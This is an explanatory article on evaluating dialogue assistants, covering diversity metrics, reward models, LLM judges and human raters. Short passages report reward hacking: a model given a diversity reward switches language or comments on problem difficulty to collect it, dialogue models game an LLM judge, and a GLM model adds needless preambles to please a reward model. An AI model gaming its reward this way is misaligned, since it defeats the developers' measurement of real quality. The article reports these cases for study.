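# Evaluating dialogue assistants with people and with reward models, and what to measure besides diversity

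## Who or what judges a dialogue assistant

A dialogue assistant is a language model that answers a user over one or more turns of conversation. Evaluating one means scoring its conversations or ranking them by quality. Developers do this constantly because a change in training can shift the replies in ways that nobody can predict by inspecting the model. Evaluation is difficult because most requests have no single right answer. For example, many different dishes could suit a user who asks what to cook for six friends.

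Teams therefore rely heavily on scores that a computer can produce without an answer key. A diversity score measures how much an assistant's replies to the same request differ from one another. A reward-model score is a single number given to a reply by a second model, trained on people's preferences. Both are easy to compute, and reports on new training methods often present them first.

### Two versions of one assistant

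Suppose a team trains version A of an assistant to give more varied replies, producing version B. Asked ten times for a cheap dinner for six, A suggests chilli nine times, while B suggests chilli, dal, baked pasta, bean stew and several other dishes. Across all the test requests, B has a higher diversity score than A and a similar reward-model score. What has the team learned about B as a conversation partner?

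The diversity score confirms that the training had its intended effect, and the unchanged reward score suggests that single replies are about as good as before. But if the test requests are all single questions, neither score can show whether B recommends a cheese bake in the fifth turn to a user who ruled out dairy in the first.

Real training methods have produced much the same pair of results. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favour the rarer of its good replies. The diversity of its story ideas rose by 74.6 per cent, while its win rates stayed close to those of standard training. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 5.49 distinct replies per prompt on a novelty benchmark, against 2.08 for a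 model trained for quality alone. It also won more comparisons on a general benchmark, where another language model, GPT-4o, was the judge.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared several ways of training a model to write more varied stories. Stories from DDPO, an earlier method, differed most in meaning by a standard automatic measure, but human raters gave them 1.8 out of 5 for quality, compared with about 4.0 for each of the two rival methods they rated. Ranking by the diversity score alone would have put the worst model first. An automatic check would also have caught this failure, since fewer than 2 per cent of the DDPO stories passed a test for a complete narrative.

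### Four kinds of evaluator

An intrinsic diversity metric gives one score to a set of replies, usually several answers to the same request, using only the replies themselves. Li and colleagues give an example in which a user wants the name of one shop to try first for a leather wallet. The original model answered Amazon in all four attempts. After diversity training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again for a different reason. An intrinsic metric would score the second set higher, but because it ignores the question, four unrelated remarks about football would score at least as well.

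A reward model takes a request, or the conversation so far, along with one reply, and returns one number. Developers train it on people's choices between replies, then use it both to train assistants and to evaluate them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job under different names, differing mainly in that metrics tend to be specialised while reward models cover many tasks. Because of this breadth, a reader cannot tell from a lower score whether the reply became less accurate or only less polite. The model also scores each reply separately, so ten copies of one good answer get the same average score as ten different answers of equal quality.

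An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare replies. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives one item, a pair or a list, along with the criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. The criteria are usually a rubric, a set of written rules for scoring one quality at a time. A team can therefore have the judge rate qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and safety separately. The team can also show it a whole conversation.

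People are the fourth kind of evaluator, and they act as either raters or users. A rater reads a conversation, usually one that someone else held, and scores it against a rubric. A user holds the conversation, normally for their own purpose, and the evidence is what they then do or achieve, along with any opinion they offer. The rater can go back to the first turn and spot a contradiction that the user missed, while the user knows whether the help worked, for example, whether dinner got cooked. A rater with ten replies side by side can immediately see the kind of variety version B offers, but a user who asks once gets one reply and can't know what the other nine would have been.

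Most public data on dialogue quality comes from raters. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Conversations*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) used 185 conversations between people and machines, which online workers or laboratory members had scored on up to ten dimensions, including empathy, trust and relevance. They also note that simulated users, today typically language models, are a common substitute for real users, but warn of a significant gap between the two.

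Raters and LLM judges can assess a single reply in its context (turn level) or the conversation as a whole (dialogue level). *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) gives an example of a dialogue-level fault, in which a speaker says they are flying to London for the first time and, some turns later, says they have been there before. Either statement could seem fine to a rater who didn't see the other.

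### When to trust a score

A score is valid to the degree that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable to the degree that repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, systematic error, which pushes scores in a consistent direction, reduces validity, while random error reduces reliability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is reliable but not valid. They tested seven LLM judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When an edit left the substance of a claim alone, the judges correctly kept their verdict about 94 per cent of the time. When an edit changed the substance enough to require a new verdict, they changed it only 32 per cent of the time.

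Researchers usually test an automatic score by comparing it with human ratings, often using Spearman's rank correlation. This compares two rankings of the same conversations, one by the automatic score and one by the human ratings. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only the order counts, so a judge that adds twenty points to every score can still reach 1.

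*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge model can give the same scores almost every time and still agree poorly with people. Two small judge models each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. One judge, LLaMA-3-8B, gave three identical scores to 97.3 per cent of the answers, but its rank correlation with the human average was only 0.26, and its scores were on average 23 points too high. Both judges are weak by current standards, so we would have to test better ones to know whether their gap is as large.

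Even leading models can agree only weakly with human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three law students and three leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate the thoroughness of legal analyses. The models' rank correlations with the students' average ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. These correlations may be low partly because the students' ratings were inconsistent, as their exact scores barely agreed beyond chance.

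"Beyond chance" has a precise meaning here. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of chance-corrected agreement, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Take two raters who each call 95 of 100 replies good and 5 bad. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 90.5 per cent of the replies (0.95² + 0.05²). Suppose they in fact agree on 92. That sounds impressive, but kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, and of the five replies that each rater called bad they have only one in common. Had each called half the replies good, the same 92 per cent would give a kappa of 0.84.

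Good assistants produce this situation because nearly everything they write earns a high mark. *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support assistants, compared an LLM judge with people on 30 dialogue examples. For one system, the judge and the people gave the same score 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. For another, they agreed 86.7 per cent of the time, but kappa fell to 0.19, mainly because the human ratings had bunched at the top of the scale. Kappa can be low in such a case even when the raters were careful, but the ratings barely distinguish one conversation from another, so they are a poor basis for choosing between two versions of an assistant.

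Training on the same score that a team later reports creates a separate problem. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for unusual four-word sequences while training it on mathematics, it often collected the reward by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) documents similar gaming by dialogue models trained on an LLM judge's score. The team trained version B for diversity, so a rise in its diversity score is weak evidence that anything else improved.

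### Why a reference reply is not enough

Dialogue researchers once tested a system by removing the last line of a recorded conversation, letting the system supply its own, and counting the words the two lines shared. The method came from machine translation, where the best-known formula, BLEU, counts matching sequences of up to four words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) showed why it fails in conversation, using an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a film. The recorded reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while the system's reply agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the system scores 0.

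Twenty-five volunteers rated 100 replies from Twitter chat and 100 from technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, scoring each from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the conversation. The analysis excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. On Twitter, the best word-overlap score, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On Ubuntu, no score correlated significantly with the ratings. Ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on which replies were good, but word overlap failed to identify them.

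Scores that compare meanings instead of words, using embeddings that represent each word as a list of numbers, did no better overall. A reply that congratulated someone who had just confessed to being very sad scored highly on them. The samples were small, and each conversation had only one reference reply. More references help somewhat, but nobody can write down every good reply to an open question. The field has since moved largely to scorers that need no reference, chiefly reward models and LLM judges.

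Diversity is also worth measuring because a request can have many good replies, and an assistant that always gives the same one leaves its users without the rest. The loss grows when many people use the same assistant. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cite studies in which help from a language model made individual texts seem more creative but made a group's texts more alike.

Training on a reward tends to bring this about. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that if two replies both earn a reward r, an assistant that gives the first with probability p earns pr + (1 − p)r, which is r whatever p may be. Nothing in the reward stops p from drifting to 1. Developers usually add a penalty that holds the trained model near its starting point, and the best solution then gives each reply a probability proportional to

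π_ref · exp(R/β),

where π_ref is the reply's probability in the starting model, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Equally good replies now keep their original proportions, but small differences in reward can still swell. With β at 0.1, a reply that scores 0.2 higher becomes about seven times as likely relative to its rival as it was before training. The ordinary Llama model that they started from, asked to invent a random person, chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. Each Astrid, scored alone, may be a perfectly good answer, and only a measure that looks at many replies together can show the repetition.

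## Measuring how varied the replies are

The meaning of a diversity score depends on which replies are pooled. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, use multi-response diversity for the score over many answers to one conversation. Ten answers to one request for a dinner idea, for example, show whether an assistant can suggest more than one dish. Test set diversity is the score over many conversations with one answer each, and it shows whether the assistant adapts to what people ask or repeats stock replies. Early neural chatbots did badly on test set diversity because they said "OK" or "I don't know" to almost anything.

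A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (Han, Kim and Chang, 2022) describes a model whose replies to one conversation differ from each other but closely match its replies to a different conversation. Version B would do this if it answered a request for a cheap dinner for six with chilli, dal, baked pasta and bean stew, and offered the same four dishes for a romantic dinner for two. A score computed separately for each request would be high both times, and the repetition would show only in a score computed on replies pooled across requests.

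Variety can also be measured across the assistant's turns in one conversation. Low variety might mean that every reply opens with the same compliment. High variety is not always good, since the assistant should give the same oven temperature in its sixth turn as in its second.

Finally, the pool can contain replies from several models, which matters to a user who switches assistants for fresh ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) borrow three scales from ecology to measure the diversity within each model, between the models' average replies, and across the whole pool. A team comparing version B with version A needs the diversity within each version, measured with the same requests, number of replies and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words).

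### Counting words

The most common measure, distinct-n, is a simple ratio:

distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

Distinct-1 counts single words, and distinct-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If no word in the pool occurs twice, distinct-1 is 1.

Self-BLEU uses the BLEU formula, with the other replies in the pool taking the place of the human reference. For m replies r₁ to r_m,

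self-BLEU = (1/m) · Σᵢ BLEU(rᵢ, all the other replies).

For each sequence length, BLEU calculates the share of a reply's word sequences that also occur in the other replies. It combines these shares with a geometric mean and lowers the result if the reply is too short. A lower self-BLEU means that the replies repeat one another less.

Suppose a user asks "What should I cook tonight?" and three assistants each give four replies totaling 16 words. Self-BLEU in this table counts sequences of up to two words and ranges from 0 to 100. The last column gives the effective number of ideas, which is based on the content of the replies.

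| Set | Replies | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dish, four phrasings | Try a lentil soup. Make some lentil soup. Cook lentil soup tonight. Have a lentil soup. | 9/16 | 8/12 | 56 | 1 |
| Four dishes, one phrasing | Try a lentil soup. Try a mushroom risotto. Try a chicken curry. Try a cheese omelette. | 10/16 | 9/12 | 41 | 4 |
| Four off-topic sentences | Paris hosted the Olympics. My bicycle needs oil. Whales sing under water. Copper conducts electricity well. | 16/16 | 12/12 | 0 | 4 |

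Four different dishes would help a user far more than four ways of saying lentil soup, yet the distinct-1 scores of these two sets of replies differ by only one word in sixteen. The four sentences that do not answer the question score best on every word-based measure.

Distinct-n also tends to fall as a pool grows, because common words recur. If the second assistant adds four more dishes in the same "Try a" phrasing, its pool has 18 different words out of 32. Its score is then 0.56, the same as that of the lentil soup replies, although the pool now holds eight dishes.

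Distinct-n tends to fall as a pool of replies grows, so it can mislead when two pools differ in size. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, had 50 replies from each model but only about three human answers per prompt, so distinct-n would have made the models look repetitive through sample size alone. Instead, they compared replies in pairs, dividing the number of four-character sequences that both replies contain by the number that occur in either, and averaged the results over all pairs. This average does not systematically rise or fall as the pool grows. Reply length can also distort a word-based score, and the models' replies were about four times as long as the human ones. When they cut every reply to 500 characters, the difference between models and people barely changed.

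### Comparing meanings

Embeddings offer a way past wording. A separate model gives each whole reply one embedding, z, and replies with similar meanings point in similar directions. The average similarity of m replies is

mean similarity = 2 / (m(m − 1)) · Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j,

where cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = zᵢ·zⱼ / (|zᵢ| |zⱼ|). The cosine is 1 for two replies that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The diversity score, mean pairwise distance, is 1 minus the mean similarity.

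Scores from different papers are hard to compare because papers can scale distance differently and use different embedding models. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos halve the cosine distance to make it run from 0 to 1, so the 0.125 they report for stories from an ordinary Llama model corresponds to an average cosine of 0.75. Davey and colleagues measured the same human answers with two embedding models and got average similarities of 0.657 and 0.727. A team should therefore score A and B with the same embedding model and not compare either result with a published figure computed with a different one.

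Two replies can share a topic and most of their vocabulary while giving opposite advice, such as "Yes, add the salt now" and "No, don't add the salt now". Stasaski and Hearst address this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A model makes this decision for every ordered pair of replies, and the score is

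NLI diversity = Σ s(rᵢ, rⱼ) over all i ≠ j,

where s is +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for entailment. Another version weights each contradiction or entailment by the model's confidence in the label.

Four replies give 12 ordered pairs, so the score lies between −12 and 12. The lentil soup replies should score near −12, and the off-topic sentences near 0 because they are unrelated to each other. The four dishes are awkward to score because a person can cook both a soup and an omelette, so a strict labeller would call the suggestions neutral and give that set 0 as well.

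To find out which measures track content, Stasaski and Hearst used two collections from earlier work by Tevet and Berant, each with 200 conversations. In one, crowdworkers had written five replies per conversation, with instructions to vary either the content or only the wording. A good measure of content should distinguish the two kinds of set. Distinct-n had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the instruction, compared with 0.59 for sentence embeddings, 0.62 for the confidence-weighted NLI score and 0.63 for human ratings. The margins of error for the last three overlap, so this test shows that distinct-n is worse, but not which of the other three is best.

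In the other collection, a language model wrote the replies at different temperatures. Distinct-n scored highest, at 0.89, ahead of human ratings at 0.81 and the confidence-weighted NLI score at 0.44. A higher temperature changes the wording as well as the content, and counting words detects changes in wording well. Distinct-n can thus confirm that a change in training or sampling has made a model's wording more varied, but it is weak evidence that users will get different suggestions.

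### Counting ideas

The effective number of ideas is easier to interpret than a distance. Someone, or some model, first sorts the replies by the idea they express. If pₖ is the share of replies with idea k, then

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is zero when every reply has the same idea, which makes the effective number 1. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4, and four ideas with unequal shares give less. Version A has chilli in nine replies out of ten and something else in the tenth, so its effective number is about 1.4. If version B's ten replies cover eight dishes, two of them twice, its effective number is about 7.6.

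Han and colleagues built a similar score, Sem-Ent, for replies to many different conversations. They sorted the replies in a training set into 20 clusters by their embeddings, counted how many of a model's replies fell into each cluster, and took the entropy of that distribution. To test the score, they had people compare sets of replies from two dialogue models, each used with four sampling methods. Sem-Ent had a correlation of 0.81 with the human judgements of diversity, compared with 0.35 for distinct-3. Both correlations are rough because they come from only eight combinations of model and sampling method. Entropy over three-word sequences, which ignores meaning, reached 0.70, so much of Sem-Ent's advantage over distinct-3 may come from using entropy instead of a simple ratio.

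The result depends on how the replies are sorted, such as whether bean stew counts as a different idea from chilli. Schaeffer and colleagues faced a similar question when they asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. A language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 replies, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 replies offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave just one, the effective number was only 1.86.

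An effective number near 2 could come from two equally popular ideas or from one dominant idea and many rare ones. Reporting the most common idea's share alongside the effective number distinguishes the two cases. Among the single-metaphor replies, 85 per cent used the river, so one idea dominated.

Like the word counts, the effective number ignores the request, so a separate check has to establish whether the replies answer it.

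### How similar is too similar?

Replies to the same question are bound to resemble each other somewhat, so an average similarity of 0.8 is not necessarily high. The interpretation depends heavily on what the figure is compared with, as a dispute over one widely discussed study shows.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots. They gave each model 100 of these queries, 50 times each, and reported results for 25 models in detail. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's replies to one query had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a description of a phone case collection, and two models from the Qwen family wrote identical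 mottos for a self-help page. The researchers called this an artificial hivemind. They also used the queries to compare reward models with human raters.

For comparison, they gave the similarity of replies to different queries, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. They call this "not a matched baseline", and Schaeffer and colleagues show why that caveat matters. Any writer who stays on topic would score well above 0.2, because two answers to the same question share a subject, vocabulary and format. A more demanding comparison uses pairs of replies that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

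Schaeffer and colleagues looked among replies from 43 of the original study's models for pairs that express different ideas. They identified the pairs by clustering the replies' embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 prompts. The pairs' typical similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, so two replies can pass it without repeating an idea.

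Part of the original effect remains. In a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues had found 61.2 per cent of same-prompt pairs above 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. Neither team could tell how much of that remainder is unusual for people, because neither had a usable set of human replies. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it after suspecting that a language model had written most of the submissions.

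A month later, Davey and colleagues added a human baseline, though for different prompts. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and generated replies with 23 models with public weights. Using the same embedding model as the two earlier studies, they found an average similarity of 0.857 between replies from the same model, 0.750 between replies from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

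The study compares one model with several people because many people now consult the same assistant where they might once have asked different friends. A fairer test of the models as writers compares different models with different people. That gap is smaller, at 0.093, but it appeared in 12 of the 13 languages. If some of the volunteers had used a chatbot, the human answers would probably look more alike than they should, and the true gap would be larger. The result supports the claim that models are more uniform than people, but it does not show how large the difference is on the original queries or for the strongest current models, which were not among the 23.

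Studies of creative tasks have found the same pattern. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers gave models each human participant's background and the same metaphor tasks. The best simulation, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 per cent of the human pool's diversity. Raising the temperature brought simulated answers closer to the human level, but only as the text became less fluent.

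The team could collect a few human answers to each dinner request and score them alongside the replies from A and B. If the mean distance is 0.15 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.35 for people, B has closed most of the gap between A and people. If people also score 0.15, A's replies were already as varied as people's, and B's extra distance needs another explanation.

Version A with an instruction to be original is a simple and useful second baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. One, which told the models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, more than tripled one measure of how many directions the replies spread in. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance, and there were many more replies to which the labelling model could not assign an idea. The instruction clearly changed the text, but the evidence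 that it produced more ideas is much weaker.

### When variety is wanted

Some requests have one right answer, so varied replies to them are mostly errors. Many turns that are not factual questions also allow little variety. Stasaski and Hearst (2023), in *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation*, link the variety a turn allows to its speech act, meaning what the speaker was doing, such as asking, thanking or apologising. "Are you free tonight?" can lead to a yes, a refusal, another date or a question about the plan, whereas "I'm sorry I kept you waiting" usually leads to some form of "no problem".

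The study tested the idea on 9,192 everyday conversations, each with five human-written replies. The average NLI diversity was 5.72 after questions and 4.29 after promises and other commitments. With finer categories, replies to thanks and goodbyes varied least. The embedding score hardly differed between the broad categories, so a team that relied on it could miss the pattern.

The NLI score is biased here because "yes" and "no" contradict each other, which almost guarantees a yes-or-no question a high score. Ratings from 28 creative writers recruited for the study give more independent support. The writers judged how far a conversation inspired different replies. In one group of conversations, they rated questions highest, apologies lower and thanks lowest. In another, they rated goodbyes lowest. One writer gave every conversation the top mark, reasoning that "creative options are without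 limit".

The expected diversity score should therefore depend on the request. In a test set full of thanks and goodbyes, a low score may be right. The team would learn more by separating open requests from closed ones and looking for a gain only on the open ones. If version B also gives several different answers to "What temperature makes chicken safe to eat?", its training has increased variety where it can do harm.

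According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended questions mostly call for varied output, but personalisation can favour more uniform replies. For example, a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas wants several dishes, all without meat.

The benefit can also depend on how many replies someone will see. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on example answers with TOFU, a method that aims to preserve variety. With one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, at least one of several attempts at a school problem was correct 88.0 per cent of the time, compared with 81.7 per cent after ordinary training. However, the average attempt was correct 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent after ordinary training. This helps a program that can check many attempts,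 but a student who asks once is more likely to get a wrong answer. Other models showed smaller changes.

### Rewarding variety without rewarding nonsense

Broken text is often varied, so it can score well for diversity. In the study by Davey and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 models appeared highly diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were producing incoherent strings. Klypa and Cherednichenko found a similar problem with λ-PR, a training method they compared with TOFU. On short stories from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, λ-PR had a self-BLEU of 3.7, where lower means more varied, compared with 22.5 for ordinary training. But an LLM judge rated the quality of its stories at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for ordinary training. TOFU fell between the two on both measures, with a self-BLEU of 12.7 and a quality score of 4.6.

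A quality gate stops a model from collecting a diversity reward with such text, by paying the reward only for replies that pass a quality threshold. The method MoDA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), uses

reward = λ_q · quality + λ_d · gate · distance − penalties,

where λ_q and λ_d are fixed weights. The gate is 1 if a reward model scores the reply at or above the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold comes from five replies that the original model gave to the same prompt, so a hard prompt has a lower bar than an easy one. The distance is the reply's embedding distance from its nearest neighbour in a group of six. With an average distance instead, one wild reply could raise the score of a group in which the other five were identical. The penalties cover excessive length, switching language and formatting faults.

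The researchers also trained versions without the gate. The model trained with only the diversity reward gave the most varied replies but had the lowest accuracy on general tests, and its accuracy collapsed in the mode meant for varied answers. A weighted sum of quality and diversity worked only within a narrow range of weights. A small weight on diversity brought modest gains, while larger weights reduced accuracy in the varied mode. With the gate, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's embedding diversity on open-ended queries rose from 0.132 to 0.482, and its average accuracy on general tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent.

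A gate is only as reliable as the quality score it uses. The reward model in MoDA favoured long answers, and a GLM model trained with it learned to add needless preambles. Removing the preambles raised the GLM model's quality score on one benchmark by 20 per cent. An example from the paper also shows that replies can differ but still share a pattern, and that some may not suit the request. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original Qwen model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. After training, its six replies named six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night", and one was a Michael Connelly crime novel that seems a doubtful fit for the request.

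Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also used a gate when they trained their story-writing model, DivLM. A story could receive a reward for variety only if it passed at least two of three checks: following the prompt, being complete and containing no commentary about itself. They rewarded differences in genre, style, tone and names. In another version they rewarded embedding distance directly, which raised the distance slightly more, but the stories varied much less in tone and style, as Goodhart's law would predict.

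Their human ratings of diversity did not closely match embedding distance, which raises a question about how people judge diversity. Three raters read each set of five stories and scored it from 1 to 5 for quality and for diversity. DDPO had a slightly higher embedding distance than DivLM (0.236 against 0.226 on the halved scale), but the raters gave DivLM 3.87 for diversity and DDPO only 2.95. A third method, DQO, was rated almost as diverse as DDPO, at 2.82, although its embedding distance was only 0.135.

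Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that poor quality may have pulled the diversity ratings down. The same people rated both, so a bad impression of the writing could easily have lowered their diversity scores too. But the low ratings might also have been accurate, since nearly all the DDPO stories were incomplete, and five fragments have fewer plots to tell apart than five complete stories. The study cannot separate these explanations.

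A team that wants to separate quality from variety could ask one group of raters to judge quality and another to sort the replies by idea, without grading them. The sorting directly gives an effective number of ideas. The task also suits people, since Tevet and Berant found that human judges are better at recognising differences in content than in wording.

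## Scoring replies with a reward model

Varied replies are useful only if they are good, and developers often check this first with a reward model. They build the model from preference pairs, which they collect by showing many people requests with two replies each and recording which reply each person prefers. Choosing between two replies is easier than scoring each out of ten, because people don't have to agree on what a seven means.

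### From preferences to a number

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual design. A language model reads the request and the reply as one text. An ordinary language model would then use its internal state to predict the next word, but a reward model has a final layer that turns the state into a single number:

r(x, y) = h · w.

Here x is the request or the conversation so far, y is the reply, h is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at the end of the text, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts.

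A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these scores to people's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

Suppose version B suggests dal in one reply and bean stew in another, and the reward model gives them 1.2 and 0.8. The difference is 0.4 and exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the formula gives 1/1.67, or about a 60 per cent chance that a person would choose the dal reply.

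Training minimises the average, over all the pairs, of

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply).

If the person chose the dal, the loss is −ln 0.60, about 0.51. If they chose the stew, the loss is about 0.91, and the correction to the difference in scores is 1.5 times as large. When 60 people out of 100 choose the dal, the average loss is lowest at a difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, so training moves the difference towards that value.

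Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Scores of 101.2 and 100.8 would also imply a 60 per cent chance that the first reply is preferred. A reply that scores zero is therefore not necessarily bad, and a 3 from one reward model is not comparable to a 3 from another. Because both replies in a training pair answer the same request, the loss does not determine how scores for different requests compare. The team should therefore give A and B the same requests and compare their scores request by request.

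The gap also doesn't show how strongly people feel. If 60 out of 100 people chose the dal, all 100 may have seen little difference between the dishes, or 60 may love lentils and 40 may hate them. The training data would look the same in both cases.

### What one number leaves out

Huo and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what mitochondria do. A short, correct reply scored 1.23 and a long, inaccurate one scored −0.92. By the formula, about 90 per cent of people would choose the short reply. But that reply was both more accurate and more concise, so we can't tell from the scores whether the reward model detected the error or only penalised the length.

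Two replies can also get the same score for different faults. The user who ruled out dairy in the first turn might ask for a dinner recipe for six in the fifth. One reply is a clear, friendly recipe for a cheese bake, and the other is a dairy-free bean stew with quantities for two. If both score 0.8, the scores don't show that the first could make the user ill, while the second only needs larger quantities. Versions A and B could also have the same average score even if B made more mistakes of the first kind and A made more of the second.

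To find out which qualities a reward model's internal state, h, captures, Huo and colleagues left each reward model unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict from h whether a reply was, for example, harmful or coherent. With GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the best average on the simpler version of the test, the classifier was right about harm 90.9 per cent of the time but about coherence only 69.9 per cent. An ordinary Llama chat model, used as a baseline, reached 67.0 per cent for coherence.

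Some of the high accuracies in this test are unimpressive. Five reward models have exactly the same accuracy on the complexity of replies, 90.9 per cent, which suggests that their classifiers may have given almost every reply the same label.

### Cheap, fast and repeatable

Teams use reward models despite these gaps because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. To get dependable human scores for 750 replies, Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 ratings, 25 for each reply. A reward model scores each reply in a single pass without generating any text, so a team can score thousands of replies after every training run.

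A reward model also gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If assistant B's average score is higher than assistant A's, the difference cannot come from a tired rater or a new group of raters. But this holds only for identical text, and users can word the same request in many ways.

### How often reward models pick the better reply

Researchers test a reward model on replies whose ranking by quality they already know. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which the best of N replies gets the highest score. With four replies, guessing would give 25 per cent.

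Earlier benchmarks mostly compared good replies with bad ones, but several from 2026 use replies that are harder to tell apart. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 cases, each with four replies in different styles. For each reply, a language model wrote a version of the request that only that reply suits. In a case about the meaning of armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for a terse, formal reply, while a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, casual one. To do well, a reward model has to change its ranking when the request changes.

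In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the better reply depends on who is asking. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a user whose criteria for a good answer are recorded. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to meet those criteria and another to miss them.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for long conversations, based on 118 six-session courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. The better reply is the counsellor's line from the source case. The worse replies were written by language models told to include subtle versions of faults that therapy clients have reported, such as not listening. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the counsellor's line in 86, 92 and 94 per cent of them.

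| Benchmark | What makes a reply better | Best pairwise accuracy | Best best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMGAP, Zhou and Li | It suits the style of answer requested | 70.0% | 49.3% (four replies) |
| Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues | It meets one user's criteria | 75.9% (highest in any of three subject areas) | None reported |
| PRMB, Zhou and colleagues | It is the counsellor's own line | 86.5% | 73.4% (five replies) |

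Best-of-N accuracy is lower because one wrong comparison makes the whole case count as wrong. A reward model that got each of three independent comparisons right 70 per cent of the time would pick the best of four replies only 34 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 49 per cent, which means that its mistakes tend to fall in the same cases. Best-of-N accuracy is more relevant for a team that generates several replies and shows the user the one with the highest score.

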